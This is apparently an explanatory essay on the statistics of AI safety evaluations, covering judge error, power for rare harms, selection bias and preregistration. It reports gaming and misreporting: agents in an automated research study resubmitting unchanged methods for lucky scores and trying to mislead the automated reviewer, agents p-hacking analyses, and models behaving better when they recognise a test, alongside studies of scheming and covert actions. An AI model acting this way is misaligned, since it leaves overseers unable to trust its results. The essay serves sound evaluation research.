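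Adding prompts does not reduce this kind of error. Messing calculated that the usual standard errors for a safety test and a political ideology test were too small by a factor of two to three. Using three judges and three wordings on the safety test would roughly halve the true standard error, at nine times the cost.

If the judge is equally strict with a model with and without the intervention, much of its error cancels in the comparison, as a forecast's consistent error did in the double ratio. The effect in percentage points still depends on the judge. An intervention that halved DeepSeek V3's harmful rate would appear to cut it by 19 points under the strictest wording and by 7 under the most lenient.

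The error does not cancel if the intervention changes how accurately the judge scores the answers. Safety training often changes a model's tone as well as its behaviour, and Zhang cites research in which small changes of style raised the share of harmful answers a judge missed, by up to 24 percentage points. A model that learned to add warnings to harmful answers might therefore score as safer than it was. Meteorologists similarly worried that seeding could change the error in radar estimates of rain.

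Using several judges is a partial remedy. *ShallowDefend* (2026), which tests a safety training method, reports results under more than one judge because the judges' verdicts were only moderately correlated. But judges can also make the same mistake. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), judges were nearly unanimous about some kinds of request and still disagreed with the human labels. The surest check is for people to label a sample of answers from both models without knowing which model wrote them.

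### The software around the model

In late 2024 the American, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes gave the same mathematics test to the same model and got different results. They traced the discrepancy to differences in how their software extracted answers and limited answer length. In a February 2026 post, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, David Gringras of Harvard gives this discrepancy as the reason for running a much larger study.

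Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested six leading models on bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and whether they refused the right requests. Each model answered 2,617 test cases in four ways, once directly and three times through a scaffold, which is software that calls a model repeatedly to complete a task. Gringras excluded 2,696 of the 62,808 answers, mostly because a provider had served the wrong version of Gemini, and analysed the remaining 60,112.

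Two of the scaffolds lowered the average safety score by 0.8 points each. Before collecting the data, Gringras had decided to treat differences within 2 points as negligible, and the intervals for both scaffolds fell inside that margin. This result is more informative than most null results from cloud seeding, which had much wider intervals.

The third scaffold, map-reduce, splits a question into smaller ones, sends each to the model in a separate call, and combines the replies. It lowered the average score by 7.3 points, with a 95% interval from 6.4 to 8.1. Most of the test questions were multiple choice, and the separate calls almost never included the answer options. When Gringras put the options back on a sample of 200 questions, four of the five models recovered between 40 and 91% of what they had lost, while the fifth, Llama 4, recovered nothing.

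The missing list of options therefore probably caused much of the apparent loss of safety. The exact share is uncertain because restoring the options also changed the instructions to each call, and because the 95% interval for GPT-5.2's recovery ran from 4 to 67%.

Answer format had a large effect even without a scaffold that removed the options. Gringras gave five models matched questions in two formats:

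| Test | Multiple choice | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy (share of answers that resisted it) | 33.7% | 53.3% |
| Bias | 94.3% | 99.2% |
| Truthfulness | 79.3% | 85.0% |
| General knowledge, for comparison | 85.4% | 76.2% |

A program scored the multiple-choice answers and a judge model scored the open-ended ones, so these gaps combine the effects of format and scoring. The study's revision shows how much scoring can matter. In February, the multiple-choice score for bias was 83.0%, which made the gap 16.2 points. The October revision raised that score to 94.3% and cut the gap to 4.8 points.

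The effect of a scaffold also differed widely between models. On the sycophancy test, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8, though the average over the five models tested barely changed.

The February post said that the models' safety rankings reversed completely from one test to another, and estimated the reliability of a combined safety score at zero on a scale from 0 to 1. The revised estimate is 0.251, with an interval from 0 to 0.879, so six models and four tests are too few to show whether a combined score is useless or quite good. In one set of 300-question samples, the reversal was only partial. The top three models came in the same order on bias and truthfulness, but the bottom three came in reverse order, which is a real problem for anyone choosing among those three.

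Gringras built the testing software mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models tested. Leaving that model out reduces the map-reduce effect to 5.6 points.

### Repeating the training

Larsen, Zhang, Messing and Gringras all tested finished models, so none of their figures includes the variation from repeating the training with a new random seed. When the intervention is a change to training, this variation matters most because the training run is the experimental unit.

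*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives an example of this noise from outside AI safety. It uses 500 programming tasks to compare two models that started from the same checkpoint (a saved copy of a partly trained model). At one point in training, the difference between them was 1.7 standard errors, which is not significant. After averaging over five consecutive checkpoints, it was 3.5 standard errors. The scores had fluctuated enough during training to obscure a real difference. Separate training runs could differ by more than neighbouring checkpoints of the same run, but this comparison does not show by how much.

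Suppose the harmful rate varies between repeats of the same safety training with a standard deviation of 2 points. The difference between one treated and one untreated run then has a standard deviation of 2.8 points, even if the intervention does nothing and the developer uses a million prompts. By Lehr's rule, detecting a real fall of 2 points would take 16 runs per arm. A developer with one run of each kind cannot estimate this variation, much like a water district that seeds one winter and compares it with the next.

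### Halving a 1% harm rate

Even if training, judge and software added no noise, most test sets would be too small to detect a modest improvement in a rare behaviour. Kaur considers an intervention that cuts the rate of harmful answers from 1% to 0.5%. For 80% power and a test at the 5% level that looks only for a decrease, the number of prompts per arm is

n = (1.645 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

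where p₁ is 0.01 and p₂ is 0.005. The first factor is about 6.18, the bracket is 0.0149 and the divisor is 0.000025, which gives about 3,680. A test that also allows for an increase needs 4,670.

HarmBench has 400 prompts, and AdvBench, another common test, has 520. Kaur estimates their statistical power at 18.7% and 22.6%, respectively. With 400 prompts, the untreated model would give about four harmful answers and the treated model about two, a difference that could easily be due to chance. To be statistically significant, the measured fall in the rate of harmful answers would have to be about one percentage point, twice the real fall. Small cloud seeding trials had the same weakness.

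Common behaviours are much easier to study. By the same formula, detecting a fall from 8% to 4% takes about 430 prompts per arm. Kaur had to assume the harm rates because developers publish few of them, but the contrast between common and rare harms does not depend on the exact figures.

### What a clean result rules out

Developers often report that a model gave no harmful answers on a test. If the test had 520 independent prompts, the 95% upper limit on the rate of harmful answers is 0.57%, or about one in 174. Dividing 3 by the number of prompts approximates this limit.

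Such a limit is of little use if the harm is both rare and catastrophic. At a true rate of one in 100,000, a service that handled ten million similar requests a day would produce about 100 harmful answers daily, but a 520-prompt test would almost certainly find none. The table uses Kaur's figures. Its last column gives the number of prompts at which a test would be ten times as likely to find no harmful answers at half the listed rate as at the listed rate.

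| True harm rate | Chance that 520 prompts give a clean result | Prompts needed for ten-to-one evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 458 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59% | 4,602 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 46,049 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 460,514 |

Kaur draws the opposite lesson from the first row and uses it to argue against critics who consider safety tests nearly worthless. If a model gave harmful answers 1% of the time, 520 prompts would almost certainly reveal it. A test with no harmful answers is about 14 times as likely at a rate of 0.5% as at 1%, so it is strong evidence of improvement when the harm is common. The same result is only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%, so it provides almost no evidence about rare harms.

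This is consistent with the low power of the same 520 prompts, because the power calculation concerns a comparison of two models before the results are known. A clean result is one particular outcome, and a model with a rate of 0.5% would produce it only about 7% of the time.

Kaur recommends finding better ways to provoke rare harms rather than using ever longer lists of prompts. Suppose a team of experts could get a harmful answer from 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. One failed attempt would then be nine-to-one evidence that the model is acceptable. When the harm rate is 0.1%, it takes about 4,400 ordinary prompts to provide as much evidence. An attempt counts as one unit even if it involves a hundred prompts, because each prompt depends on the replies to earlier ones. The team would also have to measure its success rate on a model known to be dangerous, and Kaur says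 laboratories almost never report this rate. A failed attempt would be weaker evidence if the model recognised the test and behaved better during it.

These figures apply to requests like those in the test. Kaur found that the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench differ considerably from ordinary conversations with chatbots, though they may be closer to what real attackers write.

### Comparing the same prompts in pairs

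The power calculation above treats the two arms as separate samples, which wastes the advantage of giving both models the same prompts. Miller recommends taking the difference between the two models on each prompt and calculating the standard error from those differences. If both models' scores have standard error s and their results on individual prompts have correlation ρ, the variance of the difference is

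2s²(1 − ρ)

A correlation of 0.5 therefore halves the variance. Pairing helps at any positive correlation, unlike the control variate in a double ratio, because it adds no extra measurement with its own noise.

Testing both models on the same prompts can greatly reduce the number needed when harms are rare. Suppose the intervention removes half of the harmful answers and never causes a new one. Only the prompts on which the two models differ matter, and if the intervention had no effect, each would be equally likely to favour either model. If five prompts differed, the chance that all five would favour the treated model by luck would be 1 in 32. To have an 80% chance of finding at least five, the developer needs about 1,350 prompts instead of 3,680. This is the best case, and random changes in the answers would make the reduction smaller.

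Wang shows the combined benefit of pairing and repeated sampling on a programming test with 164 questions. For a difference between two models to be significant, it had to be 11 points in an ordinary comparison, 8 in a paired one, and only 2 to 4 when Wang also averaged many answers to each question. The benefit may be smaller on a safety test, but pairing requires no extra answers when both models have already answered the same prompts.

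*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) made these methods easier to use with a free program that calculates paired tests, clustered intervals and power from a table of scores for each prompt. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) extended Miller's approach to more than two models. Four models make six possible comparisons, and in simulations of four equally good models, at least one comparison was significant 19% of the time. Dividing the significance threshold by six reduced this to about 4%.

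Chandrahas found the same problem in a published ranking of nine models by their scores on a 14,042-question test of general knowledge. After Chandrahas corrected for all 36 possible comparisons, three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models were not significant. Chandrahas had only the overall scores, and a paired analysis, which compares results question by question, might have separated more of the models. No program can correct for comparisons that are missing from its table, such as those involving earlier versions of an intervention that the developer tried and dropped.

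## Choosing the best of many attempts in AI safety research, 2025–2026

A developer who tries twenty versions of a safety intervention and publishes the best one may be reporting a chance result, as the Colorado researchers risked doing when they sorted their storms by temperature. Readers usually don't see the other versions. The developer can also search much faster, because a new attempt may take minutes instead of a winter.

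*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) lists 31 choices that can steer a result in this way. Researchers can switch models, reword the prompt, change the temperature or random seed, or allow the model more steps in one condition than in another. Once they have the answers, they can retry or drop refusals, change the scoring rule, and try several measures before choosing which to report. Most of these choices are reasonable by themselves, but three models, ten prompts, three temperatures and two scoring rules already make 180 possible experiments.

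Psychologists have many choices too, but they have to recruit and pay people for every new attempt. Developers can rerun a standard benchmark cheaply, but its questions and measure are fixed. Vaccaro argues that behavioural experiments on AI models are both cheap and flexible, so researchers face neither limit when searching for a favourable result.

As a demonstration, Vaccaro tested whether language models show anchoring, a human bias in which people's estimates shift towards a number they have just seen. Nine models, five questions and several versions of the prompt and the analysis made 2,430 combinations. Depending on the combination, the models showed a stronger bias than people usually do, no bias, or the opposite bias. Some of this variation is probably real, since models and questions differ. But a researcher could pick three models that agree and present that agreement as proof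 that the result is robust.

### Ten safety problems and 1,601 methods

Anthropic's automated research system, announced in August 2026, tries many methods and keeps the best. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, describes how teams of five AI agents, each running Claude Opus 4.8, looked for ways to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of small open models. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes and received a score. The agents shared a leaderboard and could build on one another's code. Each team worked until its scores stopped rising, for up to 48 hours, and most tried about 150 methods or more.

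The score is the share of the gap that the method closed between the original model's result and a perfect result, combined over three to five benchmarks.

| Failure | What the model does | Share of the gap that the best method closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a flawed measure of success | 96% |
| Deception | States something it knows to be false when under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in text it is processing | 79% |
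| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request in disguise | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape its answer | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions to gain an advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39% |
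| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's stated belief | 26% |

Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, who worked on seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. But the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing a score. Chen and colleagues also warn that the agents' best score is biased upwards because it is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores.

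### How much luck adds to the best score

Suppose all 150 methods are useless and their scores differ only through random error. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the highest score will on average be about 2.6 standard errors above the mean. With 10 methods it would be 1.5 standard errors above, and with 1,000 it would be 3.2, which means the first few attempts produce much of the bias.

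The safety benchmarks have about 200 test examples on average. If a model behaves well on half of them, the standard error of its score is 3.5 percentage points. The best of 150 useless methods would therefore seem to raise the score on a single benchmark by about 9 points, which is 18% of the gap to a perfect score.

Luck affects the combined score less because it is a geometric mean, which multiplies the results together and takes a root. A method gets a combined score of zero unless it improves every benchmark, and with four independent benchmarks, a useless method has a 1 in 16 chance of doing so. Under the same assumptions, the best of 150 useless methods would appear to close roughly 8% of the gap. Random differences between training runs would raise that figure somewhat, but the smallest gain in the table is 26%. The best methods therefore almost certainly had some real effect, although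 their scores are probably still too high.

The size of the excess depends on how much the methods really differ. By a formula in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026), the best of 150 scores overstates that method's true effect by an average of

2.6 × σ² / √(σ² + τ²)

where σ is the standard error of a score and τ is the standard deviation of the methods' true effects. If the methods are all equally good, τ is zero and the excess is 2.6σ. If the true effects vary twice as much as the noise, it falls to 1.2σ, because the top method is then more likely to be there on merit.

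Even that may be too pessimistic, because all the methods face the same test questions. An easy set raises every score without changing the ranking. *Winning by Peeking* (2026) measured the selection bias in software that automatically searches for good prediction models. The usual standard error implied a bias of up to 1.30 percentage points, but the measured bias was 0.27. Part of the gap arose because the measurement compared the lucky winner with a candidate that was already well chosen.

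Choosing the best result also favoured the agents over the humans. For jailbreaks, the agents tried 150 methods and the humans tried seven. If none of them worked, the best agent method would still lie about 2.6 standard errors above the mean by luck, and the best human idea about 1.4. This explains little of the actual difference, since the best agent method closed 67% of the gap and the best human idea 10%. For sycophancy, the figures were 26% and 12%, so luck could explain more of the difference.

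When versions of the research system are compared, the experimental unit is a whole run of the search, so the large number of methods does not help. Chen and colleagues repeated the sycophancy search with parts of the system removed. Without the shared leaderboard, the best score fell from 23% to 17%. Without internet access, but with a literature review prepared beforehand, it rose to 29%. They had one run of each kind, and repeated runs of the same system differed by more than these gaps, so they called the ordering suggestive.

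### Resubmitting a method for a luckier score

Some agents exploited the noise deliberately. A monitoring system flagged 39 of the 1,601 attempts as cheating. In 26 of them, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a higher score, which one agent called "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Ten attempts copied the format of a benchmark in the training data, and eight tried to mislead the automated reviewer that approved each method. Some attempts did more than one of these things. Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard, by repeating a method that already worked well and getting a lucky score, and none became a reported result.

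Rerunning the same method is good practice if researchers average the scores, but it is cheating if the leaderboard records only the highest one. Honestly trying different methods creates a similar bias, because an agent that tries fifty slightly different methods also gets fifty chances at a lucky score.

*Inference after coding agents* (2026) tested whether leading AI agents would p-hack, or try different analyses until one gives the desired result. The agents refused in one setting but p-hacked up to 100% of their analyses in another, so their restraint is hard to predict. The paper proposes running the agent again on many random subsets of the data to estimate how strongly its choice of analysis depends on the result looking favourable, and then correcting for that. The Colorado researchers could not have repeated their analysis this way, because they could not forget what they had already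 seen.

### Tests the agents could not see

Before training a model, each agent had to write a short paper describing its method and explaining why it should work. The system froze the paper before any result came in, so the agent could not invent a better explanation afterwards. However, freezing the paper does not limit the number of attempts.

The main protection against lucky scores was a held-out benchmark, a test that the agents never saw. The operating system blocked their access to its data. A method that scored high only by luck on the old questions would have no advantage on new ones. In all ten cases, the method at the top of the leaderboard beat the original model on this test. If none of the methods worked, that would happen only about once in 1,000 times.

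Chen and colleagues then used the held-out scores to choose among the leading methods for each failure, which made the winner's held-out score slightly too high as well. They therefore needed tests they had not used to make the choice. One was Petri, an auditing tool in which an AI model invents scenarios to provoke the bad behaviour and a judge rates the worst response. With the chosen methods applied, the models did better than the originals in almost every audit. The methods also improved models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

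These gains are much better supported than the ones from Climax because the search, though open-ended, had no access to the final tests.

The audits also give some idea of how much the last part of the search helped. For two failures, Chen and colleagues audited methods from different parts of the leaderboard, with 100 audits for each.

| Model audited | Deception (1 to 10, lower is safer) | Prompt injection (1 to 10, lower is safer) |
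|---|---|---|
| Original model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Method near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| Method a tenth of the way up | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Method near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winning method | 5.7 | 2.1 |

The middling methods were about as safe as the winners. The winners may have ranked highest by luck, the benchmarks may stop measuring anything useful above a certain score, or small models may be unable to become much safer. Four methods per failure are too few to tell which of these explanations is right.

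Selection can also favour a real improvement that is too narrow to be useful. When one team optimised for a single prompt-injection benchmark, its best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark, but it widened the gap by 12% on a second benchmark and closed only 2% of it on a third. A longer test on the first benchmark would not have revealed this, because the gain there was real. The method also closed 69% of the gap on the held-out benchmark, so a developer who relied on that test alone would have thought it worked generally. Anthropic had concluded from an earlier study of such agents that the main difficulty would be finding measures the agents could optimise without overfitting.

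*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) raises the broader concern that optimisation leaves behind the mistakes human reviewers are least likely to catch. It adds that AI systems with similar training may make the same mistakes. Chen and colleagues answer that they judge their methods by a benchmark rather than by fallible human review. That is a good answer for deception under pressure, which a benchmark can measure. It is less reassuring when the judge is another AI model, and it doesn't help with failures that nobody has a test for.

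### Side effects of the winning methods

The system rejected any method that significantly damaged the model's general abilities. But its instruction-following test used 200 prompts, so it could reliably detect only drops of about 11 to 13 percentage points or more. All ten winning methods passed even though each lowered the score, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points.

None of these falls was significant by itself, but if the methods had no effect on instruction-following, all ten scores would fall only about once in 1,000 times. The true damage may also be larger than measured, because a harmful method was more likely to pass if it happened to score well on this test.

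Refusing more requests is another easy way for a model to look safe. Chen and colleagues ran a week-long search on a larger model, GLM-4-32B, that audited ten safety problems at once. The highest-scoring method got 48 on a scale where 100 is perfect, but the system rejected it because the model had begun refusing more harmless requests. The best method that passed all the checks scored 22.

### Preregistering for a model that does not exist yet

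Preregistration means publicly committing to hypotheses, methods and analysis before collecting the data. It works because researchers cannot tune a plan to data that do not exist yet. If a language model is already available, a researcher can run the whole study in an afternoon, keep the version that worked, and register it the next day.

Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose a way around this. Researchers develop their procedure on current models, then register it with a rule stating which future models are eligible. They run the confirmatory test on the first eligible model released afterwards. They can try as many prompts as they like beforehand, but not on the model used for the confirmatory test.

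Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on two questions with known answers. In one, models judged whether each of 100 scientific peer reviews from 2020 was AI-written, when presumably none were. In the other, they judged which of two days in each of 100 people's food diaries had fewer calories. The later day had fewer about half the time. The team tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 20 models from four companies. A combination counted as a successful hack if the model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or picked the later day at least 53% of the time.

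| Task | Successful hacks | Failed on the next model | Worked again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews | 23 | 17 | 6 |
| Food diaries | 44 | 32 | 12 |

About 27% of the hacks therefore survived. In March 2026 the team also registered its own experiment, six days before Grok 4.20 came out. One of seven hacks that had worked on the previous model also worked on Grok 4.20.

The threshold for the food diaries was lenient, which helps explain the 27% failure rate. A fair coin tossed 100 times comes up heads at least 53 times in about 31% of trials. Across all the usable food diary results, 24% crossed the threshold, so a combination chosen because it had fooled one model was hardly more likely than any other to fool the next. The protocol had removed nearly all the benefit of searching. With the peer reviews, 12% of all usable results crossed the threshold, compared with 26% of those that followed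 a successful hack, so some of the tuning carried over.

To check whether the protocol also hid real effects, Thomas and colleagues resampled the food diaries so that the later day really was lower more often. The next model detected the change about as often as a repeat with the same model did. The typical wait for a new model was about ten days. Both tasks were simple choices between two options, so the figures may not apply to long conversations or agents.

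A developer could apply the same rule to a safety intervention, using the next suitable open model. A failure would be harder to interpret than in these two tasks, where every positive result was false by construction. If an intervention reduces deception in one model but not in the next, the first result may have been due to chance, or the intervention may work only on the first model.

### Objections to preregistration

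Some researchers argue that preregistration is pointless when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that the low cost is why preregistration is needed, since nothing else discourages researchers from trying many versions and picking the best. Such experiments are also quick and inexpensive to confirm. The second Florida trial took three summers, while a developer can often run a registered prompt on fresh questions the same day. Cost is a stronger objection for interventions that need long training runs, although developers also try fewer versions of those.

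*Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments* considers a registry for the whole field, linked to a journal that would publish negative results, and concludes that it probably isn't worth the trouble. Writing up failures takes time, and readers learn little from a failed attempt unless the researchers were competent. Companies would keep some of their work private, and some results might be dangerous to publish. These are good reasons to doubt that a complete public record is achievable, but they apply less to registering a single important test, since a developer can time-stamp a private plan and publish it with the result.

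AI models change so quickly that registered study plans can need updating. *Alignment Backfire* (2026), a set of four studies of safety interventions in groups of AI agents, updated one of its registered plans twice because the researchers substituted models, and it documented both changes. The next-model protocol avoids some of these updates by registering a rule for choosing the model instead of the model's name, but the rule has to be precise enough for an outsider to apply.

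A vague plan does little to stop researchers from choosing the best of many results. Whitetop, for instance, had hypotheses but no primary outcome. In an AI study, the plan "we will test whether the intervention reduces deception" doesn't specify the prompts, the judge, how refusals are treated or the number of training runs. In Vaccaro's template, researchers give the exact model version, the full text of the prompts and the judge's instructions, and the rules for excluding answers. In *PREP-Eval v1.0*, Carro, Burnell and colleagues also ask evaluators to explain every departure from the plan in their final report.

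*IatroBench* (2026), a test of whether models leave out important medical information, shows why that helps. Its plan excluded empty answers, but the published analysis counted GPT-5.2's empty answers as harmful omissions. Under the original plan, the main hypothesis held for five of the six models, but the result for GPT-5.2 was not significant (p = 0.08). Counting an empty answer as an omission may be justified, and readers can judge for themselves because the paper presents the planned and actual analyses side by side.

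Researchers can still explore widely and then register only the version that worked, so Vaccaro's template includes a question about how many prompts and models they tried first. Researchers could lie, but an honest count is useful even if the registered plan is imperfect. If a developer reports the best of 20 prompts, readers know that luck alone could have put its score about 1.9 standard errors above the average.

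## Whether AI safety results hold in new settings, and why, 2025–2026

Fresh questions and a registered plan protect developers from mistaking luck for an effect. But a real effect can still disappear when the model, the rest of its training or the kind of task changes. The products developers want to make safer usually differ from the experiment in all three ways. In early 2026, two teams tested the same safety intervention in different settings. The first team found a very large effect, and the second found that the effect shrank as the tests moved away from the original questions.

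### Training models on documents about AI behaviour

Language models learn partly from text about AI, including science fiction in which machines turn on people and research papers on how that might happen. Tice and colleagues suspected that models learn from such text how people expect an AI to behave, and then behave that way. They trained four models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). One learned from ordinary web text, and another from the same text with most material about AI removed. The other two learned from ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs faced a risky choice. The AIs behaved well in one model's documents and badly in the other's.

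The test had 4,174 questions. Each described a situation and offered a good action and a bad one that had some advantage for the AI, such as avoiding a shutdown. The team generated thousands of synthetic documents for each of the 2,671 questions based on articles, but none for the 1,503 based on a textbook. The table gives the share of questions on which each model chose the bad action.

| Training text | Article questions | Textbook questions |
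|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with AI material filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus documents about badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus documents about well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

The documents about well-behaved AIs had a large effect that carried over to the textbook questions, while the documents about badly behaved AIs had a small effect that did not carry over.

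The study's error bars come from asking each question in eight formats, so they leave out variation between training runs. Each run took about 20,000 hours on a high-end chip, which helps explain why researchers rarely repeat one. With one run of each kind, a 36-point gap would be significant unless the standard deviation between repeated runs was above 13 points, which seems unlikely. The rise from 45% to 51% would no longer be significant if that standard deviation was just over 2 points.

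All four models then received the same training on conversations and preferred answers, including safety examples. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text still chose the bad action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on text about well-behaved AIs. Even the model trained on text about badly behaved AIs now did better than the one trained on ordinary text.

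Tice and colleagues also found that adding the documents only during midtraining, the stage between general pretraining and the final training for tasks, gave most of the benefit. This made the method more practical, because a developer could train an existing model on the documents instead of starting again.

### OpenAI's second test

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a test of this on a model similar to o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. OpenAI made three versions of a pretrained model. In midtraining, it trained one version on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents about well-behaved AIs and another on the same number about badly behaved ones. The third skipped this stage. All three then received the same training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, much of it by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct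 answers.

OpenAI left out safety training, which could have hidden or strengthened the effect of the documents. It also checked that the three versions scored about the same on science questions and programming problems, so general ability is unlikely to explain differences in behaviour. It then ran three kinds of safety test, each further from the documents than the last.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
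| Two-option questions from the first study | The version trained on good AIs did best and the one trained on bad AIs did worst |
| Seven chat tests, including real conversations that tend to draw out deception | The two versions trained on documents did about equally well on five tests, and neither did worse than the third version on any |
| Agent tasks, including coding problems that a model can pass only by cheating | No significant difference on average |

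Even on the two-option questions, the gaps were smaller than in the first study. They were smaller still on the textbook questions, which are a little less closely related to the documents.

The chat tests show why the version trained on documents about bad AIs was useful. Without it, OpenAI could have compared the version trained on documents about good AIs only with the one trained on neither set. The good-AI version scored as well or better on every test, with substantial gains on two, and OpenAI might have credited the good example set by the AIs in the documents. But the bad-AI version made similar gains. It did better than the good-AI version on a test of concern for people's long-term well-being, although it did worse in a scenario that gives a model an incentive to blackmail someone.

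OpenAI suggests that training a model on documents about any kind of AI misbehaviour may make the subject more prominent to the model, so that later training can improve its behaviour more efficiently. This would also explain the odd result in the first study, where documents about bad AIs seemed to help after later training. Neither study tested this explanation directly. A comparison model trained on neutral documents about AI would have helped show whether the documents need to include the choice between good and bad behaviour.

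### What changed between the two studies

The second study differed from the first in several ways at once.

| | Tice and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 6.9 billion parameters | About the size of o4-mini |
| Synthetic text per model | About 5.5 billion tokens (words or parts of words) | About 340 million tokens |
| Stage | Pretraining and midtraining | Midtraining only |
| Later training | Conversations, with safety examples | Mathematics, coding and reasoning, without safety examples |
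| Tests | Two-option questions | Two-option questions, chats and agent tasks |

The amount of synthetic text may matter more than the training stage. The first study got most of the benefit from midtraining alone, so the difference in stage probably isn't the whole explanation. OpenAI used about a sixteenth as much synthetic text in total as the first study and acknowledges that this may have been too little, though midtraining for the first study's main models included only about 500 million tokens of synthetic text.

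OpenAI's model also had less room to improve, because all three versions chose the good action much more often than the models in the first study. An intervention that removes 80% of bad choices lowers a rate of 45% by 36 points but a rate of 5% by only 4 points. The relative effect could therefore have been equally strong despite the smaller gaps on the two-option questions.

The lack of an effect in agent tasks is harder to explain this way, but each version came from a single training run. If repeated runs varied with a standard deviation of 2 points, two single runs would have to differ by more than about 5.5 points for the gap to be significant. A benefit of a few points could therefore have gone undetected, or an unlucky run could have cancelled it out.

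OpenAI's result is still a good reason not to expect these documents, at this dose, to make a reasoning agent much safer. But the versions came out in the same order on the original questions, so the result doesn't suggest that the first finding was a fluke. In the second Florida trial, researchers seeded the same kind of clouds in the same place as in the first, so their failure to confirm the original result counted more directly against it.

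### Near and far outcomes

The textbook questions in the first study were a held-out test, since no synthetic document described them. They were still close to the training documents. The same AI model had written all the questions, they covered the same kinds of risk, and they offered the same choice between two actions. Good results on them suggest that the trained model had learned more than the answers to particular questions. They are weaker evidence of what it would do as an agent with files to edit and a task to finish, where nobody lists the good action as an option.

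A developer who uses such questions to predict an agent's behaviour is using the answers as a surrogate outcome. In cloud seeding, ice crystals are a surrogate for snow and also a step in producing it, so if silver iodide makes no extra ice, it will make no extra snow by that route. But answering a question about sabotage isn't a step towards committing sabotage, so an intervention could change a model's answers without changing its actions, or the reverse.

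Finding out whether the questions are a good surrogate requires trying many interventions and checking whether those that improve the answers also improve behaviour in agent tasks. The OpenAI study provides very little of this evidence because it compared only three versions of one model. The three versions ranked as expected on the questions, but that ranking did not predict how they did as agents.

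Near outcomes remain attractive because large effects take little data to detect. By the formula for comparing two proportions, a developer needs about 20 independent questions per arm for 80% power to detect a fall from 45% to 9%. If the effect on agents were a tenth as large in percentage points, with covert actions falling from 13% to 9.4%, the same power would require about 1,200 independent tasks per arm, even if training runs added no variation. Each task may also take an agent many steps, whereas a question takes one answer. Developers will therefore tend to have much stronger evidence about the near outcome than about the one they care about.

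### When a model recognises the test

A result can also fail to carry over because the model behaves differently when it knows that someone is testing it. Suppose that a model recognises a share a of the tests, misbehaves at a rate r in those, and misbehaves at a rate u in the rest. The measured rate is

a × r + (1 − a) × u

If a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test, and misbehaves 20% of the time otherwise, then its measured misbehaviour rate will be 18% when it recognises 10% of the tests. If safety training raises recognition to 60%, the measured rate falls to 8%. The developer would see the rate drop by more than half, even though the model still misbehaves 20% of the time when it doesn't recognise a test.

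Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), a study carried out with OpenAI, examined whether training against deception holds in new settings. The training used a narrow range of situations to teach models to cite and apply a written set of rules against deception. The researchers then tried the models on 26 different tests, including ones for sabotage and deliberate underperformance. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini.

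Both models, o3 and o4-mini, reason in writing before they act, so the researchers could count how often each mentioned being tested. The rate rose from 2.3% to 4.5% in o3 and from 0.9% to 5.5% in o4-mini. In counterfactual tests on o3, reasoning about being tested made covert actions less likely.

If the models always write down their suspicions that they are being tested, most of o3's improvement and at least some of o4-mini's must have come from something other than recognising tests. After training, o3 acted covertly in 0.4% of cases and mentioned a test in 4.5%. Even if every mention had prevented a covert action, the rate without such reasoning would have been at most 4.9%, far below the 13% before training. The same calculation for o4-mini gives at most 5.8%, compared with 8.7% before training.

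Dropping every case in which the model mentions a test could bias the comparison, because the training changed how often models mention tests, so the remaining cases in the two arms may no longer be alike. The trained model might mention a test mainly when the opportunity to deceive looks too convenient, and dropping those cases would remove the strongest temptations from the trained arm only. Whitetop's grouping of days by radar echo had the same weakness.

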